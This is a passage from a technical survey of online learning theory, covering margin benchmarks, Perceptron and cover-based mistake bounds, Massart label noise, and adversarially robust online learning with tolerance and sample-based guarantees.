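where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Its size is the distance from x to the boundary, and it is negative if w mislabels x. For thresholds, the margin is likewise the distance from x to θ, with a minus sign if the threshold is wrong.

Two benchmarks follow from this definition. The margin benchmark counts the examples whose margin is γ or less, and the hinge benchmark adds up a loss that grows as the margin falls below γ:

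OPT_margin = min over w of the number of rounds with mₜ ≤ γ

OPT_hinge = min over w of Σₜ max(0, γ − mₜ)/γ

The hinge loss of an example is 0 if its margin is at least γ, 1 if it lies on the boundary, and more than 1 if w mislabels it.

### Margin errors are robust errors

For a halfspace, the margin benchmark is the same as the perturbed benchmark. The adversary can replace x with any x + δ where ‖δ‖ ≤ γ.

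1. The move changes y⟨w,x⟩ by y⟨w,δ⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change cannot be lower than −γ‖w‖.
2. The adversary reaches that limit by moving x at right angles to the boundary, with δ = −yγw/‖w‖.
3. The lowest value of y⟨w,x + δ⟩ in the ball is therefore y⟨w,x⟩ − γ‖w‖, which is zero or negative exactly when m ≤ γ.

If an input on the boundary counts as an error, w makes a robust error exactly when m ≤ γ, so OPT_margin = OPT_pert for every γ. In the earlier four-point example with γ = 0.05, the threshold 0.5 has margins of 0.30, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.40. Its two robust errors are the points with margins 0.03 and 0.02, which are below 0.05.

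The proof also works for other measures of distance if the norm of w changes to match. If the adversary can move every coordinate by up to γ, ‖w‖ becomes the sum of the absolute weights. For a classifier with 100 equal weights, this sum is ten times the Euclidean length of w, so moving every coordinate by 0.01 can reduce the margin as much as moving the input a straight-line distance of 0.1.

As with thresholds, Gaussian noise gives the same benchmark at a different radius. Only the noise component along w changes the score, and it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The classifier therefore mislabels a share Φ(−m/σ) of the noisy copies. This share is at least the limit of 1/2 − ε/2 exactly when m ≤ σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + ε/2). Montasser and colleagues conclude that all three relaxed benchmarks are equal for halfspaces when γ = σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + ε/2).

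With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, γ is about 0.025. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical noise vector at this σ has length about 3.2, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary, so it is no harder for the comparator to handle than a worst-case perturbation of length 0.025.

### The Perceptron

The Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, starts with w = 0 and predicts the sign of ⟨w,x⟩. After each mistake it adds yx to w, and otherwise it leaves w alone. Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1 and that some unit vector w* has a margin of at least γ on every example. Albert Novikoff's 1962 mistake bound compares two quantities:

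- Each mistake raises ⟨w*,w⟩ by y⟨w*,x⟩, which is at least γ. After M mistakes, ⟨w*,w⟩ is at least γM.
- Each mistake raises ‖w‖² by 2y⟨w,x⟩ + ‖x‖². The first term is zero or negative because w was wrong, so the increase is at most 1, and after M mistakes ‖w‖ is at most √M.
- Since w* has length 1, ⟨w*,w⟩ cannot exceed ‖w‖. So γM ≤ √M, and M ≤ 1/γ².

At γ = 0.01 the bound is 10,000 mistakes, in any number of dimensions.

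The same argument explains why the Perceptron competes with the hinge benchmark when no separator is perfect. A mistake on an example with hinge loss ℓ raises ⟨w*,w⟩ by at least γ(1 − ℓ). If L is the total hinge loss of w*, then

M ≤ L + √M/γ.

Because M is at most T, the regret against OPT_hinge is at most √T/γ.

In high dimensions, no learner can guarantee far fewer than 1/γ² mistakes. An adversary can show the unit vector along each of 1/γ² coordinate axes once and contradict every prediction. The vector whose entries are γ or −γ, with signs that match the labels, still has length 1 and a margin of γ on every example. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general lower bound of order min{1/γ², d}. Ben-David and colleagues extended the Littlestone dimension to margins, and for linear separators in unlimited dimensions this extended dimension equals 1/γ².

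The Perceptron can also make many mistakes on data where other learners make few. *Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates* (2025) constructs examples on which the Perceptron's bound is tight. It also gives a method whose bound, unlike the Perceptron's, does not grow when the data shift away from the origin.

### Covering the weight vectors

The general cover-based learner rounds inputs. For halfspaces, Montasser and colleagues round the weight vectors instead. They choose a finite list that contains, for every unit vector w, a vector w̃ within distance γ of it. If inputs have length at most 1, the scores of w and w̃ differ by at most γ, so w̃ classifies an input correctly whenever w does so with margin above γ. A list of (1 + 2/γ)^d vectors is enough.

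If OPT_margin is 0, Halving on this list makes at most d·log₂(1 + 2/γ) mistakes. With 20 dimensions and γ = 0.01, the bound is about 153, compared with 10,000 for the Perceptron. Halving's bound grows with the dimension, though, so for this γ the Perceptron's is smaller above about 1,300 dimensions.

| Margin γ | Perceptron, any d | Cover, d = 20 | Perceptron's bound is smaller above |
|---|---|---|---|
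| 0.1 | 100 | 87 | 22 dimensions |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 153 | about 1,300 dimensions |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 219 | about 91,000 dimensions |

When no separator is perfect, multiplicative weights on the same list has regret of at most √(T·d·ln(1 + 2/γ)) against the margin benchmark. With 20 dimensions, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,030. Covering the inputs instead would replace d with d² under the root and raise the bound to about 4,560.

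The comparison also depends on inputs having length at most 1. Montasser and colleagues consider this unrealistic in high dimensions, where lengths typically grow like √d. For inputs of length √d, the two mistake bounds become d/γ² and d·log₂(1 + 2√d/γ). At γ = 0.01 and 2,000 dimensions, they are 20 million and about 26,000, so the Perceptron no longer benefits from the high dimension.

Littlestone's Winnow, another classical learner, works well on problems where few coordinates matter. Its bound is of order log d · ‖w*‖₁² · B∞²/γ², where ‖w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and B∞ is the largest coordinate of any input. Suppose every coordinate is 1 or −1 and only one of 1,000 coordinates determines the label. The Perceptron's bound is 1,000/γ², while Winnow's is a constant times about 7/γ².

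### Outliers and near misses

The hinge and margin benchmarks can rank classifiers differently. On the four points with γ = 0.05, the threshold 0.5 has a total hinge loss of 1.0 and two margin errors. The threshold 0.4 has a hinge loss of 2.4, all from the point at 0.47, but one margin error.

At γ = 0.01 the difference can be much larger. An outlier with margin −1 and a near miss with margin 0.009 each count as one margin error, but the outlier has a hinge loss of (0.01 + 1)/0.01 = 101, while the near miss has a hinge loss of only 0.1.

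The limits below show how this affects the guarantees over a million rounds in 20 dimensions, assuming the same separator is the best comparator under both benchmarks. The Perceptron's limit solves M = L + √M/γ, and the cover's limit assumes a learning rate suited to a small benchmark.

| Sequence | OPT_hinge | OPT_margin | Perceptron's limit | Cover's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outliers with margin −1 | 101,000 | 1,000 | about 138,000 | about 1,570 |
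| 100,000 near misses with margin 0.009 | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 26,200 | about 104,700 |

The cover-based learner does better than the Perceptron on outliers but worse on near misses. Its advantage on outliers is real in low dimensions. A single mislabelled example can add 101 to the Perceptron's mistake bound, but it adds little more than 1 to the cover-based learner's.

The second advantage mostly comes from fixing γ at 0.01. If all the other inputs have a margin of at least 0.01, a radius of 0.008 lowers the margin benchmark to 0 and the cover's limit to about 110. The learner described earlier that combines several radii can get nearly the same limit without knowing the right radius in advance. The Perceptron doesn't use γ, so its guarantee holds for every γ, but its best limit here is about 12,300. In very high dimensions, the Perceptron's guarantee is better even with outliers. For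 example, with 100,000 dimensions, the cover's limit for the first sequence would be about 564,000.

### What a fast learner can achieve

The Perceptron needs one inner product per round and one vector addition per mistake. The cover in 20 dimensions at γ = 0.01 can have 201²⁰ vectors, or about 10^46, which is too many for any computer to store. Whether a faster learner can replace one that uses the cover depends on the benchmark.

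If some separator has a margin above γ on every example, cutting-plane methods are fast and make only order d·log(1/γ) mistakes. They track the region of weight vectors that fit all the labels so far and predict with a vector near the region's centre, so each mistake removes a sizeable part of the region.

The hinge benchmark also allows efficient learning without a perfect separator. The hinge loss is convex in w, so it has no poor local minima where a learner could get stuck. According to Montasser and colleagues, a 2024 method by Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy has regret of order √(T·d·log(1/γ)) against OPT_hinge. It runs in polynomial time if it can sample efficiently from log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

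The count of margin errors is not convex. Ben-David and colleagues proved a dimension-independent regret bound of √(T ln T/(2γ²)) against this count, but their learner needs about T^(1/γ²) experts. With a million rounds and γ = 0.01, it needs about 10^60,000 experts, and the regret bound is about 263,000.

The best algorithms that Montasser and colleagues cite for margin errors take time exponential in 1/γ, even when learning from random samples. They tentatively conclude that "we should not expect efficient algorithms in the online setting". The online problem is at least as hard, because a learner with low regret on every sequence would also work on random samples.

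Work from 2026 has not removed this obstacle. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (November 2026) still cites the worst-case hardness of learning halfspaces. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) write that known hardness results rule out efficient agnostic algorithms even when every input has a margin.

Progress has come from restricting the inputs or the noise. For random samples with Gaussian inputs, Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, cut the time needed to output a halfspace whose clean error rate is within ε of the best from d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶) to d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5). At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the exponent of d falls from 10,000 to 100, which is still far from practical. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness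 of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives evidence that Gaussian inputs alone do not make the problem easy, assuming that Learning With Errors, a lattice problem from cryptography, takes sub-exponential time to solve.

### Online learning with bounded label noise

Researchers have made more progress on online learning with Massart noise, which restricts how the labels can be corrupted. The adversary still chooses every input, with a margin of at least γ from a true separator. Each label is wrong with a probability that may vary from input to input but is at most η, where η < 1/2.

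This noise can make the Perceptron's mistake bound useless. If every input has a true margin of 0.05 and 20% of labels are wrong, the true separator's hinge loss at γ = 0.01 averages 1.2 per round, so the bound exceeds the number of rounds.

*Online Linear Classification with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient learner that makes at most ηT + o(T) mistakes, where o(T) is a term that becomes negligible relative to T. The learner follows the gradient of a "leaky" loss. Unlike the Perceptron, which moves w only after a mistake, it moves w towards yx after every example, with weight 1 − η after a mistake and η after a correct prediction.

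With these weights, the effects of wrong and correct labels at x cancel on average if w already agrees with the true separator there. If labels at x are wrong with probability η, wrong labels push w one way with average weight η(1 − η), and correct labels push it the other way with the same average weight. An adversary could still stall the learner by choosing inputs close to the learner's current boundary, so the learner gives those inputs more weight.

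The preprint *Online Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2024) gives a mistake bound of ηT + O(T^(3/4)/γ), with running time polynomial in d per round. Because the second term shrinks slowly relative to T, the guarantee can take many rounds to become better than guessing. Ignoring constants, at η = 0.2 this takes about 12 billion rounds when γ = 0.01 and about 1.2 million when γ = 0.1.

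The first term is also weaker than a regret bound, because ηT depends on the noise cap rather than the comparator's actual errors. Suppose labels are wrong 20% of the time on 1% of the inputs and never elsewhere. Over a million rounds, the true separator makes about 2,000 errors, but ηT is 200,000.

A computationally slow learner can do far better. Ben-David and colleagues showed that if one of N experts gives the true labels, some learner disagrees with those labels at most ln N/(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))) times in expectation. For the cover in 20 dimensions at γ = 0.01 and η = 0.2, this bound is about 530, however long the game lasts. The preprint cites strong evidence that efficient learners cannot match this. Even when the samples are random and have a margin, no polynomial-time algorithm that learns only from estimated averages can get an error rate much below η.

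For random samples, recent algorithms need far less data to reach an error rate of η + ε. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) presents the Perspectron, which uses an update similar to the online one and needs 1/(γε)² samples, up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million samples, compared with about 10^11 for earlier efficient methods. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) achieves a similar sample count.

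Ma and colleagues also let the true separator change over time. Inputs are random, and the distribution of labelled examples can shift by at most Δ per round. Their efficient learner has an error rate of about η + Δ^(1/3)/γ, up to logarithmic factors. Without a limit on computing time, the excess over the best error rate would be about Δ^(1/2)/γ. With Δ = 10⁻⁹ and γ = 0.01, the two excess terms are 0.1 and about 0.003. They give evidence, based on a conjecture about low-degree polynomial tests, that efficient learners cannot improve on the exponent of 1/3.

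### Beyond linear classifiers

The margin benchmark extends to any class of functions f that output a number between −1 and 1, where the sign is the prediction and the size measures confidence. It counts the rounds in which yₜf(xₜ) ≤ γ.

Montasser and colleagues prove a regret bound for this benchmark when every function f in the class is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input changes the output by at most L times the distance moved. The learner rounds each input to a point in a cover of radius γ/(2L), which changes f by at most γ/2. If f has a margin above γ at the input, it therefore has the correct sign at the cover point. Up to a constant factor, the regret bound is the earlier one for the perturbed benchmark, where |C| is now the size of this cover and vc is the VC dimension of the functions' signs.

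Without a limit on L, a function can have a large margin even on inputs close to its decision boundary. For example, a threshold that outputs −1 below θ and +1 from θ upwards has a margin of 1 on every input it labels correctly. For any γ below 1, the margin benchmark then equals the clean one, and the bisecting adversary forces an expected regret of T/2. If the output instead rises with slope L, an output margin of γ requires a distance of γ/L from θ, and the margin benchmark is the perturbed one at that radius. Montasser and colleagues prove a lower bound for some classes on [0,1] that grows with the logarithm of L/γ, so in general the bound has to depend on how steep the functions are.

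## What changes when the learner itself must answer on perturbed inputs?

All the algorithms so far predict on clean inputs, so their guarantees do not bound M_pert, the learner's robust errors. Ashkezari studies a game in which the learner faces perturbations too, so the regret is M_pert − OPT_pert.

### The robust game

Each round goes like this:

1. The adversary shows the learner a perturbed input zₜ.
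2. The learner predicts a label ŷₜ.
3. The adversary reveals a clean input xₜ, whose perturbation set U(xₜ) must contain zₜ, and its label yₜ.
4. The learner has made a mistake if ŷₜ ≠ yₜ. The comparator has made one if it mislabels any point of U(xₜ).

A rough sensor reading might arrive first, for example, with an accurate measurement and the correct label following a day later.

The adversary can wait to choose xₜ until it has seen the prediction. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can also compute in advance how the learner would label every possible input, then show it one it will mislabel. A mistake in this game is therefore a robust error of the predictor the learner holds at the start of the round, and M_pert is the total number of mistakes.

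### Two candidates at a time

The learner's task is hard because zₜ may have come from several clean inputs with different labels. Ashkezari begins with an easier version, the orientation game, which has only two candidate inputs. In each round, the adversary shows the learner two clean inputs, x⁰ and x¹, whose perturbation sets overlap. The learner predicts a label, and the adversary then reveals the true one, which is 0 if the clean input was x⁰ and 1 if it was x¹.

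The adversary's choices again form a tree. Each internal node of an adversarial Littlestone tree has a pair of inputs (x⁰, x¹) whose perturbation sets overlap, and the two branches below it are labeled 0 and 1. Taking the branch labeled y produces the example (x^y, y). A class H shatters the tree if, for every root-to-leaf path, some predictor in H makes no robust error on any example along the path. The adversarial Littlestone dimension, L_U, is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters. When the adversary cannot perturb inputs, x⁰ and x¹ must be the same point, and L_U is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

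The learner for the orientation game keeps every predictor that has made no robust error so far. For a new pair, it compares the remaining predictors that assign 0 to all of U(x⁰) with those that assign 1 to all of U(x¹), and follows the group with the larger dimension. By the same argument as for Littlestone's algorithm, every mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining predictors by at least one. The learner therefore makes at most L_U mistakes, and an adversary that follows a path down the deepest tree can force that many.

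In the full game, z may have infinitely many possible origins. The learner handles them by comparing two at a time:

1. It lists the clean inputs that could have produced z with label 0, and those that could have produced it with label 1. An input x is on the list for label y only if some surviving predictor gives that label to all of U(x).
2. For every pair with one input from each list, it checks which of the two the orientation learner would choose.
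3. It predicts 0 if some input on the first list wins all its comparisons, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the learner predicts 1 but the true example is (x, 0). Then x was on the first list and lost at least one comparison. If the learner predicts 0 and the true example is (x, 1), then x lost to the input that won all its comparisons. In both cases, the orientation learner chose wrongly on a pair that contains the true clean input. The full learner passes it that pair with the correct label, so each mistake in the full game is also a mistake in the orientation game, and the full learner makes at most L_U mistakes. The adversary can force L_U mistakes here too, by walking down the tree and showing a point that both perturbation sets contain. So the optimal deterministic mistake bound is exactly L_U.

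Montasser and colleagues used a similar conversion in 2022 for random samples. Their dimension is defined using a large structure called the global one-inclusion graph, whereas Ashkezari's is defined using only a tree.

### The new dimension is never larger

L_U cannot exceed the ordinary Littlestone dimension d. In any adversarial tree that H shatters, we can replace each pair with a point z that lies in both perturbation sets. A predictor with no robust error on (x^y, y) assigns y to every point in U(x^y), including z. H therefore shatters the new tree, which is an ordinary mistake tree of the same depth.

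A simpler learner ignores the clean inputs and runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm on the perturbed inputs and their labels. On a robustly realizable sequence, the perfect comparator labels every zₜ correctly, so the algorithm makes at most d mistakes. So every class that is online learnable in the ordinary sense is also robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation sets are.

L_U can be much smaller than d. In the earlier example with every possible predictor and an adversary that can replace any input with any other, d is infinite but L_U is 1.

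### Thresholds are still unlearnable

For thresholds on [0,1], perturbations do not make the game any easier. Suppose γ = 0.01. The adversary bisects as before, but on the perturbed inputs, and places each clean input 0.01 away on the safe side:

- If z has label 0, the clean input is z − 0.01. Its ball ends at z, so every threshold above z is robustly correct.
- If z has label 1, the clean input is z + 0.01. Its ball begins at z, so every threshold up to and including z is robustly correct.

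These are the same conditions that the labels would impose if z were the clean input. Starting with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the clean inputs inside [0,1], the game might open like this:

| Round | Perturbed input | Prediction | True label | Clean input | Where θ can still lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | above 0.5, up to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | above 0.5, up to 0.55 |
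| 3 | 0.525 | 0 | 1 | 0.535 | above 0.5, up to 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.5125 | 1 | 0 | 0.5025 | above 0.5125, up to 0.525 |

The threshold 0.52 has no robust errors in these four rounds, although the learner was wrong every time. The adversary can keep forcing mistakes forever, so L_U is infinite. If the adversary chooses the labels by coin flips, even a randomised learner makes T/2 mistakes on average, while OPT_pert stays at 0.

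If the learner saw the clean inputs instead, the cover-based learner described earlier would make at most five mistakes, because clean inputs with label 0 stay more than 0.02 below those with label 1 however long the game lasts. The comparator and its score are the same in both games. The only difference is that the learner must now answer on the perturbed inputs, which can come arbitrarily close together.

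The same contrast appears in finite classes. With 1,024 thresholds evenly spaced from 0.4 to 0.6, the best deterministic learner makes up to 10 mistakes on perturbed inputs but only 3 on clean ones.

For thresholds on [0,1], L_U is infinite for every radius γ below 0.5, half the length of the interval, and drops to 1 at γ = 0.5. At that radius, a comparator can be robustly correct on an example labeled 0 only if its threshold θ is above 0.5, and on an example labeled 1 only if θ is at most 0.5, so the first label determines all the others.

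As in the clean game, the adversary needs unlimited precision. If the perturbed inputs have only four decimal places, Halving makes at most 13 mistakes on them.

### Tolerance

The bisecting adversary relies on placing z exactly at the edge of the comparator's ball, where the best threshold can be arbitrarily close. Making the comparator's ball slightly larger than the learner's prevents this. With this change, called tolerance, a learner scored at radius γ competes with a comparator scored at radius (1+α)γ, for some α > 0.

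Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, developed this idea for random samples, where it also reduces the amount of data that known methods need. They argue that people often believe small perturbations should not change a label but don't know precisely what "small" means, so the radius is somewhat arbitrary and there is little reason to insist on matching the best predictor at exactly that radius.

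The definition also allows perturbation sets that are not balls. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) calls the learner's sets the actual perturbation type and the comparator's the reference type. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) likewise describes competing with a larger set while the adversary is restricted to a smaller one. If there is no distance for enlarging a set, the comparator can face two perturbations in succession, which Ashtiani and colleagues liken to α = 1.

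An argument by Montasser and colleagues (2025) shows how tolerance restores a finite mistake bound. Take thresholds with the learner at radius 0.01 and the comparator at 0.015, so that α = 0.5:

1. The perturbed input z is within 0.01 of the clean input x. By the triangle inequality, every point within 0.005 of z is within 0.015 of x.
2. A comparator with no robust error on x at radius 0.015 therefore gives the correct label to the whole ball of radius 0.005 around z.
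3. The cover-based learner therefore works on the perturbed inputs too, with a cover at scale 0.005, such as the 100 points 0.005, 0.015, ..., 0.995.
4. Thresholds label this cover in 101 ways. If the comparator has no robust errors, Halving makes at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 mistakes, so at most six.

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than six mistakes, because an adversary can still force six by bisecting, even though it must leave a margin of 0.005 around each z.

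A very small tolerance is enough for a useful bound. The learner's radius in this table is always 0.01:

| Tolerance α | Comparator's radius | Labellings | Mistakes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 51 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 101 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 501 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 5,001 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.01001 | 50,001 | 15 |
| 0 | 0.01 | infinitely many | no limit |

For a general class, the learner makes at most vc · log₂(e|C|/vc) mistakes, where |C| is the covering number at scale αγ. The learner uses only the difference between the two radii, not γ. With a cover at scale 0.005, the limit of six mistakes holds whatever the learner's radius, provided that some threshold makes no robust errors at a radius 0.005 larger. The guarantee for clean inputs is the special case in which the learner's radius is 0.

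The same reduction works when no comparator is perfect. Over 10,000 rounds, multiplicative weights on the 101 labellings makes, in expectation, at most about 152 more errors than the best threshold at radius 0.015.

However, the benchmark at the larger radius can be much higher. Suppose the inputs 0.490 with label 0 and 0.515 with label 1 alternate for 10,000 rounds. At radius 0.01, the balls around them do not overlap, and the threshold 0.502 makes no robust errors. At radius 0.015, the balls overlap, so the benchmark is 5,000 and the guarantee allows about 5,152 errors. With α = 0.1, the benchmark is 0 again and the guarantee allows only about 176. A learner that does not know which tolerance suits the data can combine versions that use different tolerances, just as it can with different radii.

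### When no comparator is perfect

Without tolerance, Ashkezari bounds the expected regret against OPT_pert by order √(T · L_U · log T). The proof is similar to Ben-David and colleagues' proof for the ordinary game, but each expert runs the robust learner and updates it only in a preselected set of at most L_U rounds. On any sequence, one expert makes at most OPT_pert + L_U errors, and multiplicative weights adds at most √(T · L_U · ln T / 2). With L_U = 10 and T = 10,000, the expected regret is at most about 690.

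Ashkezari also gives a lower bound of order √(T · L_U), which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √(log T). This factor is about 3 at 10,000 rounds and 3.7 at a million. Alon and colleagues had removed the same factor for the ordinary binary game, and Ashkezari listed doing so for the robust game as an open question.

Their result already closes the robust gap for some classes. A learner can run the optimal ordinary algorithm on the perturbed inputs. Each predictor's number of errors on those inputs is at most its robust loss, so the learner's regret against OPT_pert is of order √(dT). This matches the lower bound if d is at most a constant times L_U, as it is for the 1,024 thresholds above. The gap remains only for classes that perturbations make much easier to learn, where d is much larger than L_U.

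*Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, October 2026) removed the logarithmic factor from the regret bound for the ordinary game with any number of labels, even infinitely many. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the proof, which Ashkezari and Ben-David then checked and rewrote. The proof uses experts that update only in preselected rounds, as in the robust proof. The usual analysis relies on a single good expert among roughly Tᵈ, but many others are nearly as good.

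To make this precise, they count the rounds in which an expert is wrong and a given predictor h is right. For every limit s from d to T, they weight the experts so that those with a count of at most s always hold at least (s/(2eT))ᵈ of the total weight. With d = 1 and T = 10,000, this share is at least 0.0018% for s = 1 and 1.8% for s = 1,000. The proof uses a technique called chaining, which approximates h first with a large s and then with successively smaller ones. The errors add up to order √(dT).

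The robust experts satisfy the same kind of one-sided guarantee, since one of them rarely errs when the best comparator is robustly correct. The technique is therefore a natural candidate for the robust game, but the October paper proves its bound only for the ordinary game.

### More labels and unknown perturbations

Ashkezari's exact mistake bound also holds for any number of labels, including infinitely many. Each node of the tree then has two clean inputs with different labels. The learner predicts a label if some clean input with that label wins its comparisons against every candidate with a different label. The optimal mistake bound is again the depth of the deepest shattered tree. This result covers only robustly realizable sequences.

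The learner has so far needed to know the perturbation sets. Suppose it knows only that the true rule U* for assigning them is one of N candidates. It can run one copy of the robust learner for each candidate and treat the copies as experts. If L* is the largest dimension under any candidate, multiplicative weights makes at most

L* + O(√(L* · log N) + log N)

mistakes in expectation on a robustly realizable sequence. This bound is useless if even one wrong candidate has infinite dimension.

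Ashkezari's second method avoids this by working in phases. The learner follows the majority of the copies and discards every copy that errs. When none are left, it restores them all and begins a new phase. The copy with the correct perturbation sets makes at most L mistakes, where L is the dimension under U*, so there are at most L + 1 phases.

The paper gives the resulting limit as (L + 1) · log N, but this would be 0 for a single candidate. The formula omits the mistake that can eliminate the last copy in a phase. Including that mistake gives (L + 1)(log₂ N + 1) − 1, which correctly equals L when N = 1.

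For thresholds on [0,1], suppose there are 16 candidate radii, the largest of which is 0.5. Only this radius has a finite dimension, which is 1. If it is the true radius, the learner makes at most 2 × 5 − 1 = 9 mistakes, even though it is not told the true radius and its copies for the other 15 radii have no mistake bound of their own.

### Seeing the clean input afterwards

Ashkezari's learner updates its list of surviving predictors using the clean input, which the adversary reveals after every prediction. Receiving the clean input afterward is plausible when an accurate measurement follows a rough one. It is much less plausible when someone alters an image to fool a classifier, since the attacker has no reason to reveal the original. Ashkezari asks whether a learner could do without the clean input.

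The learner can answer on perturbed inputs in two of the cases above. When the ordinary Littlestone dimension is finite, the Standard Optimal Algorithm needs only the perturbed inputs and their labels. Under tolerance, the cover-based learner also needs only these.

In general, though, hiding the clean inputs can make a class far harder to learn. Take 100 points and the class of predictors that label exactly 50 of them 1 and the rest 0. For every set of 50 points, there is one clean input that the adversary can replace with any point in that set. If the learner sees a clean input and its label, this determines the perfect comparator, which must give that label to all 50 points in the set and the other label to the remaining 50. The learner therefore makes at most one mistake.

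If the adversary reveals only the label, it can show 50 different points and contradict every prediction. Some predictor in the class fits all 50 labels, and suitable clean inputs exist for every round, so the learner has made 50 mistakes on a robustly realizable sequence. With 2n points instead of 100, the adversary can force n mistakes while L_U stays at 1. So no mistake bound that depends on L_U alone can hold for a learner that never sees the clean inputs.

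## Can a mistake bound be turned into robust accuracy on new data?

Someone who deploys a classifier usually wants to know how often it will fail on new inputs. A mistake bound does not answer this directly. It limits the total errors on any sequence of a learner that keeps changing its predictor, whereas robust accuracy describes one fixed predictor on one distribution. If new examples (x, y) come from a distribution D, the robust error rate of a predictor h is

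R(h) = probability, over (x, y) from D, that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x),

and its robust accuracy is 1 − R(h).

The simplest way to turn a mistake bound into robust accuracy on new data is to pick one of the learner's predictors at random. Suppose a learner makes at most M robust errors on any sequence, and we run it on m random examples. Each example is independent of the predictor the learner holds when the example arrives, so the expected robust error rates of the m predictors add up to at most M. A predictor picked at random from the m therefore has an expected robust error rate of at most M/m. With M = 6 and m = 1,000, that is 0.6%. But an unlucky sample or pick could give a much worse predictor, so a guarantee for a single run needs a further argument.

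### Learning from samples when the online game is lost

Random samples can also make learning possible where no mistake bound exists. For thresholds on [0,1] at radius 0.01, the bisecting adversary forces a mistake in every round when the learner answers on perturbed inputs. If the clean examples instead come from a distribution on which some threshold makes no robust errors, a learner that knows the radius can learn by choosing any threshold that is robustly correct on its whole sample.

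Let R be the set of inputs labelled 1 that lie nearest the boundary and together have probability ε. If the sample contains any input from R, the learner's threshold cannot be high enough to mislabel more than a share ε of examples under attack. The probability that none of the m examples falls in R is at most e^(−εm). The same bound holds for inputs labelled 0, so the robust error rate exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−εm). After 1,000 examples, the robust error rate is at most 0.37% with 95% confidence.

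This bound does not depend on the radius, because the inputs come from a fixed distribution rather than from the bisecting adversary, which can keep choosing inputs closer to the boundary. Inputs near the boundary are either common enough to appear in the sample or too rare to have much effect on accuracy.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that the same is true of every class with finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets are. "Improperly" means that the learner may have to output a predictor from outside the class. A simplified version of their construction shows why:

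- Take 3n inputs, all with label 1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap.
- For every choice of n of these inputs, the class has one predictor with a "hole" near each of the n, a single perturbed input to which it gives label 0. Everywhere else it outputs 1. No two predictors share a hole, so the VC dimension is 1.
- The data are spread evenly over 2n of the inputs, and the one predictor whose holes all lie near the other n makes no robust errors.

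After n examples, a learner restricted to the class can avoid holes near the inputs it has seen. At least half of the unseen inputs belong to the data, but the learner cannot tell which ones. On average, at least n/2 of its holes therefore lie near the 2n data points, so its average robust error rate is at least 25%. A learner not restricted to the class can output 1 everywhere and make no errors.

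The proof in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* combines infinitely many such groups into one class that still has VC dimension at most 1. Predictors from one group mislabel the inputs of every other group, so using them there does not help, and no sample size is enough for a learner that must choose a predictor from the class. This rules out the standard method of choosing the predictor in the class with the fewest robust errors on the sample. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, argues more broadly that robust learning has to go beyond this method.

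The general method needs a number of examples proportional to vc·vc*, up to logarithmic factors, where vc is the VC dimension and vc* is the dual VC dimension. The dual reverses the roles of inputs and predictors. It is the largest number of predictors that can produce every possible pattern of labels among them as the input varies. For linear classifiers it is equal or close to the VC dimension, but for some classes it is exponentially larger. At a VC dimension of 10, it could be as high as 2,047.

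### Cycling an online learner through a sample

The 2019 method requires the learner to know the perturbation sets. This is a strong requirement if the set is, for example, "all images that a person could not tell apart from this one". *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) replaces this knowledge with a perfect attack oracle, which takes a predictor and a labelled example and either returns a perturbed input that the predictor gets wrong or certifies that there is none. The learner can handle several kinds of perturbation at once, such as rotations and small pixel changes, by calling one oracle for each.

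Their procedure, CycleRobust, turns a mistake bound into robust accuracy:

1. Start an online learner that changes its predictor only after a mistake.
2. Go through the m training examples in order, calling the oracle on each with the current predictor.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a perturbed input, feed it to the learner with the example's label.
4. Keep making passes through the sample until one full pass turns up no failure, then output the current predictor.

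If some predictor in the class makes no robust errors, it labels all these perturbed inputs correctly, so they form a realizable sequence. The learner mislabels every input in this sequence, so if its mistake bound is M, it receives at most M of them. Every pass but the last contains at least one of these mistakes, so the procedure needs at most M + 1 passes and (M + 1)m oracle calls.

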